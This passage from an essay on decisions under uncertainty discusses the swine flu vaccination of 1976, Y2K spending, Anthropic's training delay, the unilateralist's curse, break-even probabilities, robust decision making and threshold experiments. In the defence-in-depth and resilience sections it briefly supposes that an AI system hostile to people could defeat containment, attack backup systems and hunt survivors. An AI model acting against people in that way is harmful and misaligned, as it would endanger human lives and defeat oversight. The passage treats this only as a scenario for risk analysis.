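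Sencer's memo proposed vaccinating the whole population and called for a decision within two weeks, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grow the vaccine. Ford asked to hear from outside scientists, including the rival polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. When he asked for a show of hands, every hand went up. He then offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts, and waited in the Oval Office. Nobody came, though one expert later regretted keeping quiet. Several of the scientists had assumed that the decision was already made.

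Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate people against swine flu. Trials then showed that children would need two doses of a type of vaccine that was in short supply. Insurers also refused to cover the manufacturers. In August, Congress agreed to let the government take on claims against the manufacturers, after a mysterious outbreak in Philadelphia briefly looked like swine flu but turned out to be Legionnaires' disease.

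Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after a shot. Most of the nine states soon resumed vaccination. By mid-December, more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

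In late November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and occasionally death, after a flu shot. A CDC doctor showed no interest in a single case, but others followed in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. A review estimated that the risk of the syndrome was about 11 times higher with vaccination than without, but still only about 1 in 105,000, and that the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would be followed by about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

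The pandemic never came. Only one person that autumn, in Missouri, caught swine flu without direct contact with pigs. Unvaccinated people stayed free of it too, so the vaccination programme was not what prevented a pandemic. But without a pandemic, nobody learned how well mass vaccination would have worked against one.

### What the officials could have asked

A rough comparison suggests that Ford's government had reason to prepare. Even a 1 in 2,500 chance of Mathews's million deaths means 400 expected deaths, well above the 20 from the vaccine's side effect. The comparison assumes a perfect vaccine and ignores milder pandemics.

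Whether vaccination had to start before a second outbreak is a separate question. At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because a shot takes two weeks to give immunity, while flu develops within days and can spread by air travel. Sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months if the virus had returned. The important dispute was therefore about *r*, specifically how much protection a stockpile would give compared with vaccinating at once, and the advisers never examined it.

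One adviser explained the committee's reasoning with a four-cell table of outcomes with and without a vaccination programme, and with and without a pandemic. Public health was safe in every case except a pandemic without a programme, which did avoidable harm. This reasoning assumes the programme would certainly work and have no side effects.

The study's closing chapter, *Reflections*, recommends separating decisions that have different deadlines. The egg order was urgent, but the decision to inject people was not. It also recommends that officials write down their assumptions, including how many doses each person will need and who will pay for injuries, so they can tell later when an assumption has failed. Ford had mentioned no condition except the possibility of a pandemic, so he had no grounds for changing course as long as his advisers told him that one was still possible.

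Ideally, experts would give probabilities, because two people with different numbers have to explain their reasons. But many of the doctors thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a judgement. For such experts, *Reflections* recommends a version of Alexander's question, which asks what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. It also suggests having scientists from outside the field check the logic, and spending a day listing everything that could go wrong. Sencer had prepared for the worst case and given much less thought to the most likely one, in which millions of people got shots, some of them fell ill and no pandemic came. When that happened, the CDC lost some of the reputation it would need for the next warning.

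Neustadt and Fineberg knew when they wrote that the virus had disappeared. If it had spread, a similar study might have blamed officials for leaving the vaccine in a refrigerator, as some of them feared at the time. *Reflections* acknowledges that its preferred policy has a drawback, since waiting for proof that a strain is deadly means that some people must die of it first. This is tolerable for influenza, because there is time to protect most other people after the first deaths, but it would be a poor rule for a threat that leaves no such time.

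### The Year 2000 problem

It is harder to tell whether a precaution worked when almost everyone who seemed at risk took it. Many computer programs written in the twentieth century stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banks, power grids and transport systems would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent years checking and replacing software, at an estimated worldwide cost of about $300 billion to $600 billion, including roughly $100 billion in the United States.

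Very little went wrong when computer clocks reached 2000. The fault was real, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail. In Sheffield, England, an uncorrected hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women that year and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But nobody could test beforehand whether thousands of such errors would combine into a general breakdown.

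Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, argue that much of the work to fix the Y2K bug was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States or Britain and had no serious trouble. In the countries that spent heavily, many small businesses and schools also did little and had no serious trouble. On this view, most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

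Defenders of the work reply that some of these countries depended less on computers or had newer ones, and that they also benefited from other people's spending. A bank in Milan that ran American software received the corrected version whether or not Italy had a national programme, and organisations that started late could use tools others had paid to develop.

The first reply is weak for Italy, which was a rich industrial country. The second is stronger, and it means that comparing countries understates what the work achieved. A better test would compare similar organisations that started with the same uncorrected software, only some of which fixed it, but nobody ran such a test on a large scale. The evidence counts against the belief that all the spending was needed to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything. Someone can therefore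 reasonably believe that the first $100 billion prevented serious damage and the last $100 billion prevented almost none.

### A six-week delay in training an AI model

People can also disagree about what a precaution is supposed to achieve, as a current example shows. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. No incident had prompted the delay. It will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according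 to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The next day the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published an estimate of the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

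The delay may still have worked, since Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. If the main danger is theft of the model, six weeks of security work could be valuable even if it postponed nothing. If the danger is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can learn to control them, two or three days will make almost no difference. And if the danger is that a less careful developer takes the lead, a delay by one careful company might make things worse. Suppose someone divides the risk equally between theft and a careless rival, and thinks the delay cuts the first by a tenth and raises the second by a tenth. They should put *r* at zero.

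People disagree about how much a slowdown would threaten the American lead in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too, and ChinaTalk concludes that it would shrink the lead less than many people assume. The analysis covers slowdowns across the American industry, so it is less reassuring about a company that slows down alone.

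Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if the company kept it up as AI progress accelerated. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and any mistake in the model would affect both.

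Outsiders also cannot easily check the precaution itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It accepts that the company probably did move something, because an October filing to investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even if outsiders knew that the delay took place, they still would not know whether the security work was any good.

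Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI companies should adopt imperfect safety measures early and keep revising them, much as they release early versions of products. Research thorough enough to justify the measures in advance could take decades. He suggests that critics judge a company less by how rigorous its first version is than by how often it revises that version and whether it lists its open questions and eventually answers them. Like Cotra's hope for a timely scientific consensus, this approach suits dangers that appear gradually better than those that appear without warning.

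### When the most optimistic party decides

Uncertainty about a measure becomes more dangerous when any one of several parties can carry it out alone. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the side effects would outweigh the benefits, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even when every party wants what is best for everyone.

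Suppose a measure would do more harm than good, and each of *N* parties has an independent probability *q* of wrongly judging it beneficial. All of them get it right with a probability of (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one acts wrongly is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If five parties each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty parties it is 88%. The risk rises even if no party becomes more reckless, because the group acts on its highest estimate of the benefit. That estimate is usually too high, just as the winner of an auction often pays too much.

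The curse also works in reverse when every party has to agree, because the most pessimistic party then decides. If five governments must all ratify a useful treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a party in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The parties can share evidence and reasoning before acting. Each can also ask what it would believe if it turned out to be the only one in favour, and require a larger expected benefit before acting. Or they can follow a rule such as majority voting while keeping their own opinions. In the five-party example, a majority vote gives the wrong result only if at least three parties misjudge the measure, which has a probability of about 0.9%.

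In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work at a conference in Asilomar, California.

A serious objection is that progress has often depended on people who refused to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such rebels' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the vote could include people affected by the decision, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. They accept that the principle could make matters worse where institutions already discourage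 independent action too strongly.

The calculation also assumes that the parties make independent errors. The scientists who met Ford voted unanimously, but they had heard much the same case for vaccination, and some thought he had already decided. Such a vote protects a group much less than the 0.9% figure suggests. Conformity is easiest to defend for irreversible acts such as releasing an organism, but even then only if people with doubts say so before the group decides.

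### Prevention, response and resilience

If nobody can be sure which precaution will work, one answer is to use several that would fail for different reasons. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide precautions into three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience helps some people survive a global disaster and rebuild. For an engineered pandemic, screening DNA orders is prevention, vaccines and quarantine are response, and refuges with stored food are resilience.

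Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is the product of the three chances of failure. If a disaster has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then becoming global and a 5% chance of then killing everyone, the total risk is 0.1%. Halving any of these chances halves the total. A funder should therefore not assume that all the money should go to prevention just because it comes first, especially if the cheapest ways to prevent the disaster are already in place.

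Spreading the effort also protects against being wrong about *r*. Suppose a funder can pay for three measures, each with a 50% chance of working and halving one of these figures. If all three are prevention measures based on the same theory of how the disaster would start, they might all succeed or all fail together. There would then be a 50% chance that none worked, and on average 56% of the original risk would remain. With one measure in each layer and independent chances of success, the chance that none worked would fall to 12.5%, and on average 42% of the risk would remain.

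The layers are never fully independent. A nuclear war could destroy both vaccine factories and food stores, and laboratory work on a response can weaken prevention if a pathogen escapes. The best division of effort also differs between threats. Nobody can prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so only the later layers are worth funding for that threat. For mirror bacteria, if Glass is right about countermeasures, most of the effort should go to prevention. An AI system that worked against people might defeat a response that would contain an accident, and could seek out survivors. But food stores could help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, so a funder can justify them without knowing which of the three is most likely.

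## Measures that people with different estimates can accept

Two people can often support the same precaution without agreeing on how likely the threat is. They only have to agree that it is likely enough to justify the precaution, and even a very low probability can justify one that is cheap and effective.

### The break-even probability

Solving *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* for *p* gives the break-even probability, *p*\*, where *C* is the cost of the precaution, *r* the share of the risk it removes and *L* the loss:

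*p*\* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

The table applies this to a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and a worried person who puts it at 20%, the two medians at the end of the 2023 debate. The other figures are illustrative and assume a loss of $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability | Sceptic (0.12%) | Worried person (20%) |
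|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 0.01% | Accepts | Accepts |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 10% | Rejects | Accepts |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | Rejects | Accepts |

The sceptic's and the worried person's estimates differ by a factor of 167, but both accept a $1 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk. The sceptic should be willing to pay up to $12 billion for such a measure, and the worried person up to $2 trillion. Their disagreement about the odds matters only if the price is between those two figures.

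In the last row, the sceptic also doubts that the measure works. She would accept it if she believed it removed more than about 0.8% of the risk. That may be hard to show, but the alternative is to persuade her that the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and eight weeks of organised debate barely changed the sceptics' estimates.

One of those sceptics, quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". That holds for any measure worth taking even if the chance is below 1%, but a measure that is worth taking only if the chance is above 10% makes sense at 25% and not at 1%.

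The formula can mislead people in two ways. A larger *L* lowers every break-even probability in proportion, and $100 trillion is a low value to put on the end of humanity. At $10,000 trillion, the trillion-dollar measure breaks even at 0.1% and the sceptic narrowly accepts it. Cheap measures can also overlap. If twelve measures cost $1 billion each and all guard against the same tenth of the risk, the sceptic should pay for only one, even though each looks worthwhile by itself.

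### Testing measures against many futures

Often the parties cannot agree on *r* or *L* either. Kalra and colleagues show how much such assumptions can change a result. Protecting New Orleans against the strongest hurricanes would cost about $20 billion. The expected benefit is $1.3 billion if the analyst discounts future benefits at 7% a year, assumes such storms stay as rare as now and counts only direct losses. It is $46 billion if she discounts at 3%, expects the floods to become five times as frequent and uses a fuller estimate of the damage. Supporters and opponents of the project can therefore both find reasonable assumptions that favour them.

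Robust decision making, a method that Lempert and others developed at RAND, starts with the measures instead. It has four steps:

1. The parties list their goals, the measures they might take and everything they are unsure about. Nobody has to give up an assumption.
2. Analysts calculate how each measure would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those assumptions.
3. They identify the conditions under which each measure fails. The parties revise the measures to fix the failures, and the analysts test them again.
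4. The parties compare the measures that remain, weighing how often each one fails against its cost and difficulty.

In the last step, the parties still have to judge probability, but only whether the conditions under which a measure would fail are likely enough to justify choosing a different one.

Analysts often compare measures by their regret, which is how far a measure's result in a given future falls short of the best result any available measure would have achieved. In an example from Kalra and colleagues, a local government is choosing among three plans for a forested river basin, and its experts disagree about future rainfall and demand for timber. One plan is best if the future resembles the past. If rainfall and timber demand both rise, that plan scores −2 and another would have scored 3, so its regret is 5. The regret of the other two plans never exceeds 1. Officials who want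 to avoid a very bad outcome can therefore reject the first plan without deciding which expert is right.

People can also use the method without a computer model. The table below uses invented numbers to show a government considering what to do about mirror bacteria. Each cell gives the total loss, including the cost of the measure, with the regret in brackets. A disaster counts as a loss of 100.

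| Measure | The bacteria would die out | They are dangerous and screening works | They are dangerous and builders evade screening | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 100 (99) | 100 (80) | 99 |
| Screen buyers of mirror DNA | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 101 (81) | 81 |
| Ban all mirror chemistry | 20 (20) | 20 (19) | 20 (0) | 20 |
| Screen buyers and ban building the organism | 5 (5) | 5 (4) | 25 (5) | 5 |

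Suppose the government starts with the first three options. Screening fails if builders can evade it, and a ban on all mirror chemistry gives up useful drugs without any benefit if the bacteria would have died out. The government could then add a fourth option that combines screening with a narrow ban. This option is close to the best choice in all three futures, though never the best. Ellington, who expects mirror bacteria to die out, and Glass, who fears for the biosphere, could both accept it.

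However, the result depends on how bad the disaster is. If its harm is set at 10,000 instead of 100, and the combined measure still allows a fifth of that harm when builders evade screening, the measure's greatest regret rises to 1,985. The ban on all mirror chemistry, with a greatest regret of 20, then becomes the choice. When the stakes are large enough, one far-fetched future can determine which measure is chosen, much as in Pascal's mugging.

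The parties can limit this problem by calculating how likely that future must be before it changes their choice. If the disaster would cause a loss of 100, the broad ban has a lower expected loss than the combined measure only if evasion is more than 75% likely. If the loss would be 10,000, the threshold is 0.75%. They may still disagree about whether evasion is more than 0.75% likely, but they no longer have to settle every other assumption first.

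### A water plan in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California used robust decision making to test its 2005 water plan. Climate projections for the region ranged from a 19% fall in winter precipitation to an 8% rise. Analysts calculated the plan's cost in 200 possible futures and found it unacceptably high in 120. The plan did worst when the climate was drier, the agency could import less water, and less rain soaked into the ground.

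The agency then proposed eight additions, such as using water more efficiently and recycling storm water. It chose to expand recycling and surplus water storage soon and keep the rest of the plan flexible, which cut the number of high-cost futures from 120 to 25. Kalra and colleagues report that the analysis helped win support even from customers who doubted climate change.

This is encouraging, although Lempert worked on the analysis and co-wrote the paper that reports its success. The drop from 120 to 25 does not measure a change in probability, because the analysts did not weight the futures by likelihood. Stored water is useful in any drought, so the customers who doubted climate change may have been persuaded by the measures themselves rather than by the method.

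A study of the Great Lakes involved people who trusted different kinds of evidence, as the two sides in the AI debate do. Boating, hydropower and environmental groups first said which water levels they would find unacceptable. Analysts then worked out which climates would produce those levels under each plan for controlling the flow out of Lake Superior. The study board considered how plausible those climates were only after this analysis, with some members relying on climate models and others on historical records. Two plans did well across a very wide range of climates. Because even these would fail in some plausible climates, the board also recommended adjusting the chosen plan as conditions changed.

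### Agreeing without a shared theory

Sunstein, the critic of strong precautionary principles, uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for compromises in which people accept a decision without settling the theory behind it. For instance, judges who hold different theories of free speech can agree that a particular protester should go free.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this kind of agreement for AI policy. They think it suits urgent problems when the disputes about them are unlikely to be resolved soon. Some AI researchers focus on present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worry about much more capable future systems. The two groups differ over how much uncertainty is acceptable before acting, and over whether the failures of present systems are small versions of future ones. Stix and Maas argue that the groups can still support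 the same policies, and that if they quarrel in public, policymakers may start to treat them as competing interest groups.

The evidence offered for unity among researchers comes from earlier technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on concrete policy goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public dispute in the early 2000s and arguably missed a chance to shape policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the difference. The missile scientists had also agreed on something specific to oppose, so their success is weak evidence for the value of a vaguer agreement.

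The best-known joint statement about AI risk is much vaguer. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

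The sentence gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. Keeping it short and vague helped, because each further detail would have reduced the number of people willing to sign.

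The drawback emerged later, when governments had to choose measures. A minister deciding whether to license AI developers or pause training learns nothing about *r* or *C* from the statement. By 2026, Bengio was urging the UN Security Council to act at once, while the companies that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei run were still developing more capable models. Both courses are compatible with the statement they all signed. A signatory who thought it implied strict limits may feel misled when another signatory opposes such limits, which could make the next agreement harder to reach.

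Stix and Maas accept that incompletely theorized agreements are a stopgap and that vague ones may have little effect on policy. People can agree that suppliers should screen everyone who orders mirror DNA without agreeing on the reasons, and suppliers will still know what to do. If people agree only that mirror bacteria are a priority, they still have to decide whether to require screening.

### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

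People also disagree about *L* because only some of them count future generations. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that voters would not accept the policies this argument justifies. A government that followed it would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

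Shulman and Thornley propose that governments value preventing deaths in a catastrophe the same way they already value preventing deaths on the road. US agencies use evidence such as the higher wages for dangerous jobs to estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. The Department of Transportation's lowest estimate based on this method is $7 million for each death prevented.

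They apply this to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety, and they expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and calculate the benefit as follows:

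1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

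The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting anyone outside the United States. The benefit to Americans alive today is still $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious, and with less cautious ones they find benefits over 20 times the cost.

The argument does not depend on counting future generations, but it does require estimates of *p* and *r*. Shulman and Thornley use published estimates that imply a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe this decade, so the package has to remove about a twentieth of that risk. To support the claim that it would, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This relies on an intuition that someone with a low estimate of the risk may not share.

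If the package removes the same share of a smaller risk, it breaks even on the cautious assumptions when the risk is about 1.1% per decade. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that some disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is about 1.2% per decade, and the chance of five billion deaths must be lower. A typical superforecaster might therefore reject the whole package but accept its most cost-effective parts. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per death and a 3% discount rate, the break-even point falls to about 0.5% per decade, and more sceptics would accept the whole package.

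Shulman and Thornley still see a role for longtermism. They think governments should build refuges that would help civilisation recover but do little for people alive today, if voters are persuaded to pay for them.

### Measures that help even if the threat is not real

Some measures have everyday benefits that arrive whether or not the threat is real. If those benefits are worth *B*, the net cost is *C* − *B*, and the break-even probability becomes

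*p*\* = (*C* − *B*) ÷ (*r* × *L*)

In the earlier example, everyday benefits of $990 billion would lower the break-even probability of the trillion-dollar measure from 10% to 0.1%, just low enough for the sceptic to support it. If *B* is larger than *C*, even someone who considers the threat impossible should support the measure.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures in their package pass this test. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. By their figures, the measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so they would have to prevent about 19% of such pandemics to pay for themselves. Shulman and Thornley think 20% is easily achievable, but that is only slightly above the break-even point. Someone who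 expects the measures to prevent only 10% would count $16 billion a year in benefits, and protection against something worse would have to be worth the remaining $14 billion.

Some climate precautions are easier to justify than others. Repairing leaky water pipes is nearly always worthwhile, whatever happens to rainfall. In 2008, Copenhagen's water managers planned new drains for 70% more runoff than the city had at the time. Extra capacity costs little to add at the design stage but a great deal later, and it would also serve a growing population. Kalra and colleagues warn that solving a present problem does not always help with a future one. A canal carrying water from another river basin may be a solution to today's shortage, but it can take decades and billions of dollars to build, and rainfall may have changed by the time it opens.

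People who want a measure because of the threat have a reason to exaggerate its everyday benefits. A sceptic can check by working out the cheapest way to get those benefits. If a $1 trillion programme produces $990 billion of benefits that another programme could produce for $200 billion, the threat still has to justify the extra $800 billion.

### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making it the central goal of AI policy because leading experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it is. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is safer whether they fail because of a software fault, a criminal or an AI system that nobody controls.

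Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore argue that alignment and access restrictions can't be the only defences, and that resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, should become central. They also expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligent AI would overcome every such limit, and that this assumption leads the critics to focus on slowing AI down.

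In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be like other powerful technologies, such as electricity. Resilience would be useful in either case.

A worried person can agree about the hospital and still think that resilience does little to prevent extinction, since a hostile AI might attack the backup systems too. For her, *r* is small and the measure is worthwhile mainly because of *B*. Her agreement therefore doesn't settle whether governments should also limit the training of more capable models. If governments treat resilience as a substitute for such limits and she is right about the danger, the regret could be enormous.

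Experts also disagree about what "resilience" means. More than 50 of them gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* People who manage backups took it to mean restoring data that an AI agent had deleted, while governance teams thought of evidence for regulators. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, so the choice of definition will affect how a lot of money is spent.

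### When people agree for contradictory reasons

Economists often assume the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that a shared preference should not settle the matter if people hold it for different reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. *Philippe Mongin*, an account of his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident.

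People can support the same precaution because they expect it to have opposite effects. Suppose a government proposes licensing companies that train advanced AI. A safety campaigner supports the proposal because she is 80% sure it will slow AI development. An investor supports it because he is 80% sure it will reassure the public and speed development up. Each gains 10 units if development goes the way they want and loses 15 if it goes the other way.

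| Effect of the licences | Campaigner | Investor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Faster development | −15 | +10 | −5 |

Each of them expects a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 units, so both vote for the licences. But they are in effect betting against each other, and if their gains and losses can be added together, the pair will lose 5 units whatever happens.

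In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a fix, which is to apply the Pareto principle only to choices that involve identical beliefs. Society's probability is then a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities, and its values are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the chance that licences slow development is 50% and the expected total is −5, so society rejects the licences.

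In 2014, Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler suggested a test that doesn't require anyone to choose weights. A measure passes if everyone prefers it on their own estimates and there is at least one shared set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. The licences fail because the campaigner would support them only if the chance of slower development were above 60%, and the investor only if it were below 40%. The $1 billion measure at the start of this section passes because the sceptic and the worried person would both accept it at any shared probability above 0.01%.

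This test is more useful for speculative threats than Mongin's stricter standard, because people who support a precaution against one almost always have somewhat different reasons. Mongin did not think spurious unanimity undermined democratic decisions in general. A government may be entitled to introduce licences that everyone voted for, but it should not treat the vote as evidence that the licences will do any good.

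Before voting, the campaigner and the investor could each write down what they expect the licences to do. They would see that they want opposite things, and that one of them will probably demand repeal once the effects are clear. They might still agree to try the licences for a year if they first agreed which results would end the trial.

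## Unknown danger points and triggers agreed in advance

People may agree that a danger is real and agree on what to do about it, yet still do too little. Some dangers grow gradually until they cross a threshold that leads to catastrophe, and often nobody knows where that threshold is. A fishing fleet can take a little more each year until the stock collapses, and warming may pass a tipping point beyond which an ice sheet melts whatever people do. This threshold uncertainty weakens cooperation because no party can tell whether its own effort will be what prevents catastrophe.

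### Why a known danger point holds a group together

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and give them to the group. Every chip given paid each member €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The cheaper chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions and the more expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air, although the experimenters did not mention climate to the players.

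Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and nine players give 15 each. If the tenth also gives 15, she pays €6 and gets €0.75 back. If she gives fewer, she loses €15, and giving 14 would save her only €0.95. The group misses the threshold if any player gives less than 15, so the players don't need an enforcer.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With her €0.05 return, she gains €0.20, but an expensive chip costs her €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten players together. The group therefore does best if it gives 200 chips, while each member does best by leaving the expensive chips to the others. While the total is below 100, even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than it returns.

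Before giving anything, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Neither was binding. The table gives averages in chips per group, with ten groups in each row.

| What the players knew | Target proposed | Pledged | Given | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 |
| Threshold but not loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 |
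| Loss but not threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 |

Groups with a known threshold avoided catastrophe 18 times out of 20. In those groups, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one person gave far less. Groups with an unknown threshold set themselves higher targets but gave only about half of what they had pledged. Four of these 20 groups lowered the chance of catastrophe to between 80% and 93%, but catastrophe still occurred in all four after a spinning wheel set the threshold.

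Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. This is encouraging for people who disagree about how bad a disaster would be, but the loss in the game was always between €10 and €20, and even a €10 loss was worth avoiding. The players also knew that the danger was real. Giving 15 chips cost a player €5.25 after her own returns, so a player who doubted the danger would gain from giving them only if she put the chance of a €15 loss above 35%. Even when the danger point is known, a group may therefore fail to cooperate if some members doubt that there is any danger.

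Barrett and Dannenberg think their results explain the climate negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries agreed to keep warming below 2°C, then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. This closely resembles their results, but the cost of the cuts and opposition at home could have produced the same gap.

### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, each chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 ÷ *w*, which is worth €15 ÷ *w* to its buyer. An expensive chip costs her €0.95 after her own return. If the others are doing their share, she gains by doing hers only when

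15 ÷ *w* ≥ 0.95, or equivalently *w* ≤ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line. They report results from 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Threshold in chips | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
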